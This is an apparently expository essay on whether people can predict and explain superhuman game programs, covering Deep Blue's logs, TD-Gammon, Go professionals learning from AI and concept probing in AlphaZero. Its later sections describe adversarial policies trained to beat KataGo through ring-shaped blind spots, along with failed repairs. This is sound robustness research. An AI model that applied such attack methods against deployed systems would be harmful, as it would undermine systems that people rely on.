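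Regan and Biswas illustrate the difficulty with a game from the 2008 world championship match, in which Kramnik fell into Viswanathan Anand's trap. On move 29 Kramnik captured on d4 with a knight that Black's queen could take. He had evidently seen that if the queen took it, his rook could attack the queen and a knight behind it, leaving him a pawn ahead. Stockfish also rates the capture as good at search depths 9 to 14. At depth 15 it finds Anand's reply on move 34, a knight move that lets a black pawn through to promote. Kramnik had not foreseen this reply, and he resigned.

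The pattern holds well beyond this game. Regan and Biswas analysed players' mistakes in a set of more than 1.08 million moves from over 17,500 games. For each rating level, they found the average depth at which the engine starts to prefer the best move to the one played. This depth was near zero for novices and rose steadily with rating, but only just passed 10 for the best players in the world. Engines reach depth 10 in milliseconds. So the moves that even a world champion is likely to miss are mostly those whose merits appear only beyond depth 10, and someone predicting an engine's moves would presumably miss them too.

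These rates change as people learn from the programs. Keren cites a large study of professional Go by Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023), which found that human decisions became both better and more novel after superhuman programs appeared. The decisions were better by an engine's standards, which suggests that professionals now agree with engines more often, though a move can be good without being the engine's first choice. The increase in novelty suggests that a network trained only on older games would now predict professionals' moves less well. A program's move can therefore become easier to guess even if the program doesn't change. The high prior that a recent KataGo network gives to move 37 also illustrates this.

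### Which misses decide the game

A player who can guess 60 per cent of an engine's moves would get 24 right and miss 16 in a game of 40 moves. Many of the misses may be harmless, because the player's move was as good as the engine's or nearly so.

Keren measured how much a few strong moves are worth. He had two equally weakened copies of Stockfish play each other, while a full-strength copy could replace a small number of White's moves with its own. It made these replacements either at random moments or only when its move had a much better expected result than the weak copy's. The last column converts each score into an Elo lead.

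| Moves replaced | White's average score | Rating lead with that score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | about 10 |
| 1 at random | 0.512 | about 10 |
| 5 at random | 0.585 | about 60 |
| 1 well chosen | 0.67 | about 120 |
| 2 well chosen | 0.77 | about 210 |
| 3 well chosen | 0.85 | about 300 |
| 4 well chosen | 0.91 | about 400 |

A single strong move at a random moment gained almost nothing, presumably because the weak copy would often have played the same move or one nearly as good. Four well-chosen moves gained about 400 points, the difference between a strong club player and a master. Humans would probably gain less, since Keren found that they score about 0.08 less than engines from equally good positions.

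This experiment shows that when the players are fairly weak, the value of superior play is concentrated in a few moves, but it doesn't show that those moves are hard to guess. The strong copy stepped in when the weak one was about to make a serious mistake, and the right move at such a moment may be one that any decent player would see.

It matters a great deal whether the decisive moves are the surprising ones. In each row of this table, the forecaster guesses 24 of 40 moves correctly, and four of the 40 decide the game.

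| Chance of guessing each decisive move | Rate on the other 36 moves | Decisive moves missed, on average | Chance of guessing all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 57% | 0.4 | 66% |
| 60% | 60% | 1.6 | 13% |
| 30% | 63% | 2.8 | 1% |

The overall matching rate is 60 per cent in every row, so we can't use it to tell which kind of forecaster we have. The 30 per cent in the last row is the rate at which 2,700-rated players found moves whose merits emerged late. That row is the most realistic if a superhuman program beats strong players mainly with such moves. That seems likely, since players of that strength seldom lose by overlooking something simple, but Regan and Biswas did not measure how often late-emerging moves decide games.

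A forecaster may at least be able to tell when a prediction is likely to be wrong. Anderson and colleagues tried to predict human mistakes in solved endgames, using 24.6 million positions from fast online games between amateurs and 880,000 from games between top players. Features of the position predicted mistakes much better than the player's rating or the time left on the clock. The number of legal moves and the number of those that were mistakes provided much of the information. When only one move was right, players made mistakes more often if they had more moves to choose from.

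On this evidence, a strong human could probably guess half or more of a superhuman program's moves in Go or chess. Throughout the game, many positions offer several good moves and nobody can say which one the program will pick, but the choice usually makes little difference to the result. The unpredictable moves that defeat a strong player probably come in a few positions, where the best move looks wrong to him because he can't calculate far enough ahead.

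## What experts could explain afterwards

A player who misses a move during a game may understand it a week later, when they know the result, have no clock running, and can use a strong program to check the alternatives. People mean different things when they say an expert has explained a move, so the table separates four kinds of explanation.

| Explanation | What it provides | How to check it |
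|---|---|---|
| Story | A plausible reason for the move | Often impossible |
| Demonstration | A line of play, or many played-out games, in which the move works | Look for a better defence |
| Principle | A general idea behind the move | See whether people who learn it find good moves in new positions |
| Trace | A record of what the program computed | Alter the computation and see whether the move changes |

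Suppose a program gives up its queen and delivers checkmate with a rook four moves later. An explanation that the program "was playing for an attack" is a story. A demonstration would show the four moves and every defence the opponent could have tried. A principle might be that a king hemmed in by its own pawns is vulnerable to a rook on the back rank. A trace would list the positions the program examined and the score it gave each one. Chess players may learn nothing from a trace, but a principle may help them even if nothing like it happened inside the program.

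Stories are the easiest explanations to produce, because a clever expert can find one for almost any move. Fan Hui's remark that tradition doesn't constrain AlphaGo would have fitted move 37 equally well if it had been a blunder.

### A faulty move and its legend

Kasparov won the first game of his 1997 rematch against Deep Blue. Near the end, when any expert in the audience could see that the program was losing, it moved a rook to d1. Kasparov pushed a pawn to within one square of promotion, and the game was over. Murray Campbell, one of the program's engineers, said in an interview with Foo (2014), *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*, that the program had been calculating a move that would prolong the game as long as possible, but at the last second a bug made it play a random move instead, which was very bad.

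The bug is well documented. In *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, Hyatt at first called the claim of a random move nonsense, but he conceded when another forum member quoted *Behind Deep Blue*, a book by the program's chief designer, Feng-hsiung Hsu. Hsu wrote that Deep Blue had selected a different rook move. The same bug, which involved the program's time management, had already made a smaller version give away a pawn in a training game. A colleague fixed it on the night after Kasparov's win.

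In his book *The Signal and the Noise*, the statistician Nate Silver later argued that Kasparov took the odd move caused by the bug for "a sign of superior intelligence", as quoted by Boyd in a talk for the University of Houston. In Silver's account, Kasparov was still shaken in the second game, when he resigned a position he could have drawn.

There is much less evidence that the move affected Kasparov. Campbell had heard that Kasparov's team stayed up that night looking for the logic behind it, but he called the effect on Kasparov a theory and said he didn't know whether it was true. When Kasparov's aide Mig Greengard asked him about it for Foo's programme, Kasparov replied that the idea was ridiculous and that the move hadn't influenced his later play. He might have denied it out of pride, but Hyatt had never seen him say anything to support the story either.

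The retellings disagree about which move it was. According to the journalist Finley, some place it at the end of the first game and others at the beginning of the second. He quotes the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan praising it as a refined way of "defending while ahead". Seirawan can't have been describing the rook move, because Deep Blue was losing when it played that move. People seem to have merged a random move from one game with an admired move from another.

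The one expert we know read depth into the random move is Hyatt, not Kasparov. Before he accepted that there had been a bug, Hyatt suggested that the rook move might have been the best one Deep Blue could see. Another forum member pointed out that this would have required an incredibly deep search. Hyatt knew chess programs well and was writing about fifteen years after the game, without time pressure. The explanation appealed to him because it fitted what he knew about Deep Blue, whose moves usually did have reasons behind them.

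### What Deep Blue's logs add

In 2000 IBM released the logs that Deep Blue had kept during the match. They show which move the program rated best at each depth of search and that move's score in hundredths of a pawn. For an older program like this, we can therefore compare experts' explanations of its moves with records of its search.

Kasparov was far more disturbed by the second game, in which he suspected that a human had helped the machine. According to Greengard, he had set the kind of trap that computers always fell for, and Deep Blue didn't take the bait. On move 37 Kasparov expected the queen to go to b6, which he thought would win a pawn. Deep Blue quietly moved a bishop to e4 instead. Hyatt reproduces the log:

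| Search depth (single moves by either side) | Score for queen to b6 | Score for bishop to e4 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.53 | not preferred |
| 10 | 0.55 | not preferred |
| 11 | 0.32 | 0.37 |

Deep Blue rated the queen move highest for the first half-minute and dropped it after about three minutes, when a deeper search lowered its score. The bishop move scored a twentieth of a pawn higher. Hyatt gave the position to a later engine, Crafty, which also started with the queen move and then switched to the bishop. He concludes that the queen move doesn't win a pawn and that Kasparov had miscalculated. The log is strong evidence against the claim that a human helped, since it records an ordinary search whose result changed as it went deeper.

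In *Komodo 8*, Albert Silver (2014) presents other parts of the logs alongside grandmaster John Nunn's notes on the games. Nunn called Deep Blue's 26th move in the second game, a pawn advance to f4, stunning for a computer. He explained the move by the principle that a position already under pressure may collapse if you open a second front against it.

The log that Albert Silver prints shows that Deep Blue considered another move, although he says it never did. At depth 10 it scored a bishop retreat above the pawn advance, by 0.45 to 0.41, and at depth 11 it scored the pawn advance higher again, by 0.46 to 0.43. Komodo 8, a much stronger engine from 2014, chooses the bishop retreat. Nunn's principle is good advice and may well be why the pawn move was strong. But Deep Blue evaluated positions with more than 6,000 separate parameters, and the log contains only their total, so we can't tell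 whether anything in the evaluation corresponded to a second front.

Commentators can also be quick to credit a program with a mood. Nunn described one of Deep Blue's pawn moves in the first game as a desperate attempt to disturb White's plan, but the program's logged score at that moment was within a quarter of a pawn of equality.

Kasparov's resignation in the second game shows the harm in relying on a story about how a machine plays instead of a demonstration that the position is lost. Deep Blue had just played a rook to a6, a serious mistake, though its log put it more than a pawn and a half ahead at every depth printed. Kasparov could have saved the game by moving his queen to e3. Within seconds of being given the rook move, Komodo 8 cuts its estimate of White's lead from about 2 pawns to 0.4. Greengard says that Kasparov assumed the computer would never allow such an escape, and that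 against a human he would have thought a miscalculation possible and tried it.

### Backgammon players accept moves without reasons

In the 1990s, backgammon experts had a better way to judge a program's odd moves. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes how IBM's TD-Gammon, a neural network that learned backgammon by playing against itself, changed how experts played the first move of the game.

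For about thirty years, nearly every expert who opened with a roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 had used the 1 to move a checker from the 6 point to the 5 point, which is called slotting. The opponent will often hit that checker and send it back to the start, but if he misses, the player can quickly build a strong blocking position. TD-Gammon preferred to split the two checkers at the far end of the board by moving one from the 24 point to the 23 point.

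The former world champion Bill Robertie published the program's analysis in 1992. A few top players tried the split and won notable tournaments with it, and by 1995 slotting had almost disappeared from serious play.

Robertie's article included a rollout, which is a demonstration suited to a game with dice. A computer takes the position after each candidate play and finishes the game thousands of times with different rolls. The play with the better average result is assumed to be the better one. An example with invented numbers shows why so many games are necessary. If the result of a single game typically varies by s points, the typical error in comparing two plays after n games each is

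s × √(2/n)

Suppose s is 1.2 points and one play is really better by a tenth of a point.

| Games for each play | Typical error in the comparison | Chance that the worse play comes out ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.17 | 28% |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | almost none |

Nobody plays the same position a thousand times in tournaments and records the results, so experts could hold a slightly wrong belief for decades without noticing. In this case players couldn't settle the question from experience, and a plausible explanation of how the old play built a strong position quickly was enough to keep it in fashion.

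A rollout can also contradict an opinion that every expert shares. In the final of the 1988 backgammon World Cup, Joe Sylvester, the highest-rated player in the world, rolled 4-4. He hit an opposing checker and moved two of his own from the 11 point to the 7 point to strengthen his blockade. Three world-class commentators approved of the play. TD-Gammon would also have hit, but would then have moved its two rear checkers from the 21 point to the 17 point. Experts would have rejected this because they considered the 21 point the better defensive position. TD-Gammon's rollout scored the program's choice nearly a tenth of a point higher than Sylvester's.

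Most experts accepted the result. After seeing this and similar cases, they worked out the principle that the 17 point is generally a much better forward position than people had realised.

One weakness of a rollout is that an imperfect program plays both sides, so it shows only which play works better when TD-Gammon continues against itself. Tesauro thought this mattered little in practice, since even rollouts by programs of intermediate strength had proved reliable in most ordinary positions. Still, slotting returned to favor for the roll of 2-1 in 2006.

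TD-Gammon could also choose the right play from inaccurate estimates. Its estimates were commonly off by a tenth of a point or more, which is as large as the difference between a good play and a poor one. But the positions it compared after a roll were very similar, so its errors on them tended to be about the same. If two plays are really worth 0.20 and 0.15 points and it overestimates both by 0.12, it scores them 0.32 and 0.27 and still picks the better one. An expert who used the program's estimate of the position to explain the play would therefore be relying on an inaccurate number.

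### What Go professionals learned

Lee Sedol said after his match that AlphaGo had made him wonder whether the moves he knew were right. If professionals found usable principles in the programs' moves, they should now play better than before in positions they have never seen a program play.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, looked for this in more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played from 1950 to 2021, using the first 60 moves of each game. They had KataGo choose its own best move in every position and compared the winning chances:

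quality = 100 − (winning chance after KataGo's move − winning chance after the human's move)

If KataGo's move leads to a 52 per cent chance of winning and the human's to 49 per cent, the human's move scores 97. By this measure, professionals hardly improved between 1950 and 2016. Their scores rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of strong Go programs in 2016 and 2017.

They also recorded the first move in each game that produced a sequence never seen before in their collection. These new moves began to come earlier, and they improved more than other moves did. The table shows differences from ordinary moves before 2016–17, calculated from their regression, in percentage points of winning chance per move.

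| | Before strong programs | After |
|---|---|---|
| Other moves | 0 | +0.60 |
| First new move of the game | −0.61 | +0.50 |

Moves that left the known paths used to lower a professional's chance of winning by about 0.6 percentage points more than other moves did, and afterwards by about 0.1 points more. A gain of 0.6 points per move adds up to about 18 points over a player's first 30 moves, if the opponent has not improved. KataGo calculates these chances assuming that both players play at its own standard. The advantage is smaller between people, because both players will make larger mistakes later.

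Shin and colleagues tested whether the professionals had memorised good moves without learning any principle. They left out the moves that matched KataGo's first choice, about 40 per cent of all the human moves, and the rest still showed the improvement. Quality also rose for moves 21 to 50, although 99 per cent of games have left all known sequences by move 21. It rose too for replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would have run out.

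To test whether the new moves came from the programs, researchers added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the collection, dated just before the change. Any move that people had copied from those games would then no longer count as new, but the trend hardly changed.

These tests rule out the simplest kind of copying, but players could still have copied in less obvious ways. Much of Go consists of local sequences in the corners, and a professional can play a memorised corner sequence on move 30 even if the whole-board position has never occurred before. A move can also differ from KataGo's first choice and still be one the player learned from another program. And because the study uses KataGo to rate moves, adopting habits that strong programs share counts as improvement whether or not it helps people win. The study gives good evidence that players learned something they could use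 in new positions, but it can't show how much of that they could put into words.

From 2016, professionals could study AlphaGo's games, but at first they saw only its moves. Later they could run strong programs themselves and see the alternatives, the estimated winning chances and the expected replies. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making (2020)* analysed 1.3 million professional moves and found that players learned once they could observe the programs' reasoning and not just their actions. The blogger Karlsson, drawing on work by Shin and two co-authors, puts the turning point 18 months after AlphaGo's victory, about when the free program Leela Zero appeared.

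Professionals don't seem to have learned much from a superior player's moves until they could ask a program to demonstrate variations. But once programs like Leela Zero were released, professionals could also enter their own games and find out at once where they had gone wrong. They might have improved from that feedback alone, even without seeing any variations, and the timing of their improvement fits either explanation.

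Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, also compared 749,190 professional moves from before and after the public release of a strong Go program. Play improved most early in the game, when uncertainty is greatest, and players' moves matched the program's suggestions more often. We would expect some of this if the players had studied openings at home. It also suggests that principles from the programs were most useful where exact calculation helps least.

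### Looking for concepts inside AlphaZero

Neither the backgammon rollouts nor the Go studies examined what happened inside a program. The record of AlphaZero's search is easy to read, but the network's evaluation of each position is much harder to interpret because it comes from thousands of unlabelled intermediate numbers. Deep Blue's 6,000 parameters, by contrast, were things its designers had chosen to measure.

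McGrath and colleagues used a method called probing to find that AlphaZero learned about material before king safety. Suppose a network describes each position with three internal numbers. Two positions in which White has a bishop give (2, 5, 1) and (1, 6, 3), and two without one give (2, 1, 1) and (3, 2, 4). The second number is 5 or 6 with the bishop and 1 or 2 without it, so a simple rule can detect the bishop from that number. A researcher finds such a rule, usually a weighted sum of many numbers, on one set of positions and tests it on others. If it still works, the network contains the information in an easily readable form.

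Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, ran similar tests on a late layer of AlphaZero's network, which represents each position with 16,384 numbers. They measured how often a weighted sum of these numbers was higher for a position with a concept than for one without it. With a random rule, this would happen about half the time.

| Human concept | Correct on new positions |
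|---|---|
| Which pieces are on the board | 99% |
| Which opening the position came from | 99–100% |
| Themes from a collection of strategic exercises | 92% |
| Features that Stockfish's developers had defined | 76% |

Ten examples were often enough to find a good rule for the pieces. These results show that the network contains much of what people know about chess, though AlphaZero never saw a human game. But a network can contain information that it doesn't use, so Schut and colleagues also artificially strengthened a concept inside the network. AlphaZero's moves then became more typical of that concept, which is better evidence because it ties the concept to the choice of move.

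A probe can find only what the researcher thought to look for. Schut and colleagues make the same criticism of Sadler and Regan's description of AlphaZero's style, because it starts from ideas that human players already had.

### Teaching grandmasters a new idea

Schut and colleagues then tried starting from AlphaZero's own play. They took two versions of it, one 75 Elo points stronger than the other, and collected positions in which the two preferred different moves. The versions differ in these positions because of something AlphaZero learned late in its training, so that knowledge is unlikely to be elementary.

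In each position, Schut and colleagues ran AlphaZero's search and compared the line of play it preferred with inferior lines it had examined and rejected. They looked for a weighted sum of AlphaZero's internal numbers that was higher at every step of the preferred line than at the same step of the rejected lines. Suppose one number is 3, 4 and 6 at successive steps of the preferred line and 2, 2 and 1 in a rejected line, while the other numbers show no pattern. A rule that uses only that number tells the two lines apart. They favoured rules that use few numbers, because they define a concept as a small, self-contained unit of knowledge. They also looked for sums that were lower throughout the preferred line, since a plan may consist of avoiding something.

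This produced many candidates, and a lot of them were familiar ideas or accidents of a single position. Two filters reduced the number.

The first filter kept only concepts that AlphaZero could teach to a weaker program. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 per cent of the positions typical of the concept. Schut and colleagues trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. For comparison, they trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped it much less. With the concept's positions, it learned in 50 rounds of training what would have taken 10,000 to 100,000 rounds of self-play. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

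The second filter tests whether the concept is new. Schut and colleagues fed the network 17,184 positions from human games and the same number from AlphaZero's. The network's internal numbers varied in 8,269 independent ways for AlphaZero's positions and 7,857 for the human ones, although the positions themselves were about equally varied. They then tried to rebuild each concept from each set's patterns, and kept it only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the better match. This removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Of 1,000 candidates, 24 would pass the first filter and about 17 would pass both.

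A concept is "new" here if AlphaZero's network represents it better with patterns from its own games than with patterns from human games. A grandmaster might still know the concept but rarely have a chance to use it.

In one of the resulting positions, most players would continue their attack near the enemy king by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to c1 to regroup on the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues print part of its search, in which White keeps the advantage against several replies. These lines demonstrate the plan of switching sides, which a player can try in other positions.

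Four of the world's leading grandmasters, including former world champions, took part in a test of whether people could learn plans from AlphaZero. They first tried to solve positions without help, then studied AlphaZero's moves in examples of each concept, and then took another test. All four found more of AlphaZero's moves on the second test. Their comments also suggested that they understood and appreciated its plans, though given the Deep Blue case, we should give more weight to the scores.

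Unlike the student program, the grandmasters had no comparison group. Schut and colleagues compared each player only with his own earlier score. The players may have improved because they had warmed up, or because they noticed the answer was usually a quiet regrouping move and stopped looking at the obvious attack. If each score had been equally likely to rise or fall by chance, all four would still have risen one time in sixteen. A second group of grandmasters who studied random positions from AlphaZero's games would have made the result much more convincing.

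If the result holds, strong players can learn a principle from AlphaZero's play without anyone stating it in words. They were shown positions and moves and had to find the common idea themselves. The weighted sum that Schut and colleagues extracted is a small piece of a trace, but a player can't learn from it what to look for on the board.

### Which moves get explained

An optimist can point out that experts have had considerable success in making sense of machines' moves. Deep Blue's bishop move, which had made Kasparov suspicious, turned out to rest on an ordinary calculation. Backgammon players adopted a play they had rejected for decades. Go professionals improved in unfamiliar positions, and four grandmasters apparently learned ideas that researchers had extracted from a network. In each case, people with enough time and the right tools could learn from moves that had looked wrong or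 baffling.

Published accounts may overrepresent the successes, because researchers probe for concepts that have names and commentators write about the moves they can explain. Schut and colleagues went further than anyone else described here in looking beyond human ideas, but they kept only concepts that a student could learn from a limited set of examples. They also assumed that a simple weighted sum can represent each concept, and they acknowledge that they may have missed concepts that it can't. Nobody has explained the 97.6 per cent of concepts that failed the first filter, so these aren't evidence that experts can explain what the systems learn. They aren't direct evidence against it either, because many of them were probably accidents or old ideas.

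The sceptic's case is strongest for moves that rest on judgement. Kit Woolsey, one of the world's best backgammon players, analysed dozens of TD-Gammon's games. He thought it had a definite edge over people in vague positions where calculation doesn't help, while people could still beat it in technical positions by calculating the best play. So the program was at its best in positions where it is hardest to demonstrate why a move is right. Similarly, a strong player can see the likely continuations of move 37 without much trouble, but the explanation may be only that they favour Black slightly in the long run, which teaches very little.

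Players can still acquire this kind of judgement through practice, much as they did before there were strong programs, but they may not be able to explain it. Many amateur Go players have given up old corner sequences because they heard that programs rate them poorly, but couldn't say what is wrong with the sequences. Some professionals probably do know, and others may only have a better feeling for such positions than they used to.

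On this evidence, failing to predict a move is a poor reason to think that nobody will ever understand it. Researchers still don't know how many of a superhuman program's moves people could come to understand. To find out, they would have to draw a random sample of moves that strong players had failed to find, give experts time and an engine to study them, and test the experts' explanations on new positions. None of the studies here did that, and their successes come from moves that somebody had already picked as interesting or teachable.

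## When the forecast of victory fails

AlphaGo lost a game to Lee Sedol, and human players beat AlphaStar and early versions of OpenAI Five. Most of those winners were very strong, and a forecaster who gives a program a 90 per cent chance of winning should expect it to lose occasionally. Losing almost every game to a weak player is a different kind of failure. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a player that human amateurs could easily beat, yet it won 973 of 1,000 games against KataGo, the strongest Go program then available to the public.

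### A beginner that beats KataGo

Wang and colleagues' player is an adversarial policy, a strategy trained to beat one particular opponent rather than to play well in general. They trained it much as DeepMind trained AlphaZero, except that it played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself. The adversary learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to simulate KataGo's replies. Wang and colleagues could give that network any position and read its output, but they did not use its weights.

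The adversary would have learned little from losing every game, so it first played early, weak versions of KataGo. Whenever it won often enough, it moved on to a harder opponent. The last opponents used KataGo's strongest network with more and more search.

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass. Playing without search, KataGo would pass when it expected to win by about 135 points, but under the scoring rules in use it was about to lose by 86. Some people suspected that it was passing out of politeness, as a human might in a clearly won game. Wang and colleagues replied that they had switched off its human-like options and that it had trained under these rules. When they barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, the adversary lost every game.

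They trained another adversary against the patched program, and this one found a much more serious weakness. It also worked against KataGo without the patch:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Ten million simulations take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. Even with 4,096 simulations per move, KataGo has an estimated rating of about 5,120, while the highest rating any human has reached is 3,877. By the Elo formula, a player with that rating would win about one game in 1,300 against it.

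The adversary played over 2,300 games on the KGS server and ranked around 17 kyu, a novice level. One of the paper's authors, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 as White.

### Why KataGo misjudges rings of stones

A group of connected stones stays on the board as long as it has at least one liberty, an empty point next to it. In this invented position, KataGo plays Black (B) and has formed a ring around some white stones (W). White has surrounded the ring, and x marks the only empty point.

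| W | W | W | W | W | W | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | B | B | B | B | B | W |
| W | B | W | W | W | B | W |
| W | B | W | W | W | B | W |
| W | B | W | W | x | B | W |
| W | B | B | B | B | B | W |
| W | W | W | W | W | W | W |

If it is Black's turn, Black can play at x, capture the eight white stones inside and save the ring. If Black plays elsewhere, White plays at x and captures all sixteen stones of the ring. An amateur would see this at once, but KataGo often plays elsewhere.

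Wang and colleagues describe a typical game in which KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90 per cent before move 10, because the adversary had opened so badly. At move 20 the adversary began to place a small group that looked dead. KataGo surrounded the group, and from move 74 the adversary slowly surrounded KataGo's encircling stones. KataGo could have saved them at any time until move 189, with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find.

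David Wu, KataGo's creator, suspects that the network counts liberties by passing information from stone to stone. In a ring, the information would come round again, and the network would have no way to distinguish liberties it had already counted from new ones. It could count the one liberty of the ring above several times and evaluate the group as safe.

An experiment supports the view that the ring shape is responsible. Wang and colleagues changed the colour of a single stone to break the ring, without changing the best move or the safety of any group. The evaluations of many versions of KataGo changed dramatically. This rules out a general difficulty with crowded positions as the explanation, but it doesn't show that the network counts liberties in the way Wu suggests.

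KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99 per cent until shortly before it lost the ring of stones, often until one move before. So a forecaster who relied on that estimate would have been as wrong as one who relied on the program's rating.

More search corrects some of KataGo's losing moves, but not all of them. In ten positions where KataGo had made the losing move with 1,600 simulations, it found a winning move in five with 50,000 simulations and in eight with 500,000. Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million simulations per move, and it still chose a losing move in all five when given a billion.

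### Playing the attack by hand

A person can exploit this weakness without a computer's help, although a computer was needed to find it. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and co-author of the paper, studied the adversary's games. Then, with no computer help during play, he won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on the Go server KGS, a version of KataGo that someone else had set up.

Pelrine also beat the program, a much stronger player, after giving it nine handicap stones, which are free moves at the start. A human professional with that advantage would beat practically anyone, human or machine. Pelrine won by exploiting one mistake that he knew the program would make.

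The adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had not trained against. Its search still predicted replies as if the opponent were KataGo, so the predictions were often wrong. People did better because they understood the plan and could adapt it. Pelrine beat Leela Zero, and other players have since used rings to beat ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

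Nobody has reported trying the attack on AlphaGo or AlphaZero themselves, since DeepMind never released them. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Timbers and colleagues, who trained an attacker against a replica of AlphaZero. The attacker won 90 per cent of games when the replica played without search and 65 per cent when it ran 800 simulations per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that the replica with that much search was at least as good as a top-200 professional.

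### Attempts at repair

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions with rings. By May 2023 the original adversary could no longer win a game against the new network when that network used search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired program, and the adversary won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 simulations, again by using rings.

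Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this repair and two other defences. First, they trained attacker and defender in turn for nine rounds, so that KataGo would encounter many kinds of ring. They also suspected that KataGo loses track of a large ring because its network processes small neighbourhoods of the board and combines them layer by layer. For the second defence, they therefore trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly.

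| Defence | Win rate of new ring attacks | Attacker's training, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, until May 2023 | 47% at 4,096 simulations | 13% |
| The same, until December 2023 | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
| The same, until May 2024 | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% at 4,096; 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 78% at 65,536 | 467% |

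Each of the first three rows has a different attacker, and Wang and colleagues stopped training the first one because of a conference deadline. The rising figures therefore don't show that the repair made KataGo weaker against rings. The transformer's attacker took more computing power to train than the transformer itself, because the transformer had trained only briefly. Even so, the transformer had won two of three games against professionals. It lost 2.5 per cent of its games against the original adversary, which hadn't trained against it.

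One of Tseng and colleagues' attackers found a weakness that did not involve rings. It got the December 2023 version of KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, in a place where the rule against repeating a position then stopped KataGo from recapturing. The attacker won 91 per cent of games when KataGo used 512 simulations, enough for clearly superhuman play, but it was much less successful against deeper search.

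KataGo could learn to stop any attack it had met. After nine rounds of defensive training, it lost only a few per cent of its games to the earlier attackers, and this training used about an eighteenth as much compute as training the attackers. But slightly different rings still beat it. Humans see all these rings as the same problem, so someone who can handle one can handle the rest. The defensive training also made KataGo weaker in ordinary games, where the original version beat the nine-round version 66 per cent of the time.

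Getting stronger at ordinary Go did not by itself protect a program from the adversary. Tseng and colleagues found that their transformer program became more vulnerable to the original adversary as it improved. Wang and colleagues noticed something similar in a very early version of KataGo, which often captured stones it had no need to capture, as human beginners do. Some of these captures happened to save the large group that the adversary was attacking.

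Recent work on other games and tasks also suggests that withstanding old attacks is a poor predictor of withstanding new ones. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested six defences against 432 attackers and found that the most successful attackers were mostly different for each defence. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) studied programs that play the card game Legends of Code and Magic. Programs that were closely matched against each other were 28 points apart against an opponent trained to beat them. The study used only one training run for each defence, so the size of this difference is uncertain.

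### Three players and one rating

KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. AlphaStar's training league also contained cycles like this, but this one includes both a novice and a player stronger than any human.

No set of ratings can represent such a circle. KataGo's rating would have to be higher than the amateur's, the amateur's higher than the adversary's, and the adversary's higher than KataGo's. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90 per cent of the time. If all three play equally often, each wins half of its games, so the Elo system gives them the same rating. It then forecasts 50 per cent for every pairing, which is wrong by 40 percentage points. Raising A's rating would improve the forecast for A against B but worsen the forecast for A against C.

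KataGo's rating stays high and the adversary's stays low because both play mostly ordinary opponents. Both ratings are useful for predicting games against those opponents. But in their direct games the adversary scored 97.3 per cent, which corresponds to a lead of about 620 points. To predict this pairing, a forecaster has to know how these two players, or players like them, have done against each other.

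Wang and colleagues' estimates of KataGo's strength also depend on results being transitive, because they chain games between different programs. That assumption is reasonable for predicting how KataGo would do against professionals who play ordinary Go, but the estimates can't show that it would beat every lower-rated opponent.

### A surprising move that was a blunder

When a much stronger player makes a strange move, a weaker player should usually suspect that the move is good. A spectator who applied this rule while KataGo left its threatened ring of stones undefended would wrongly conclude that its moves were good for a reason she had missed.

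The rule holds only for a program that rarely makes mistakes. Suppose she is 95 per cent sure that ignoring the threat is a mistake, and that KataGo makes this kind of mistake nine times in ten in positions with rings. The probability that the move is a mistake and KataGo plays it is then 0.95 × 0.9, or 0.855. The probability that the move is sound is 0.05, and we can assume KataGo would play it in that case. After seeing KataGo play the move, she should therefore still be about 94 per cent sure that it is a mistake, since 0.855 / (0.855 + 0.05) is about 0.94.

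The relevant error rate is therefore KataGo's rate in this kind of position, and its record in ordinary games is almost no help in estimating it. Before anyone knew about rings, a sensible spectator would have used the overall record and trusted the program. She could still have checked the threat herself, because she doesn't need to understand the rest of the board to count the ring's liberties and see that White can capture it next move.

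The adversary's moves could also mislead someone predicting the winner. It opened badly and gave up most of the board, which is normally good evidence that a player is weak. The adversary was weak, but that didn't mean it would lose.

### Fortresses and other blind spots

Chess engines misjudge some positions that a beginner can understand. In a fortress, one side has more pieces but no way to break through. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* gives an example in which White has the extra pieces, but Black can draw just by moving his king and declining the rooks that White offers.

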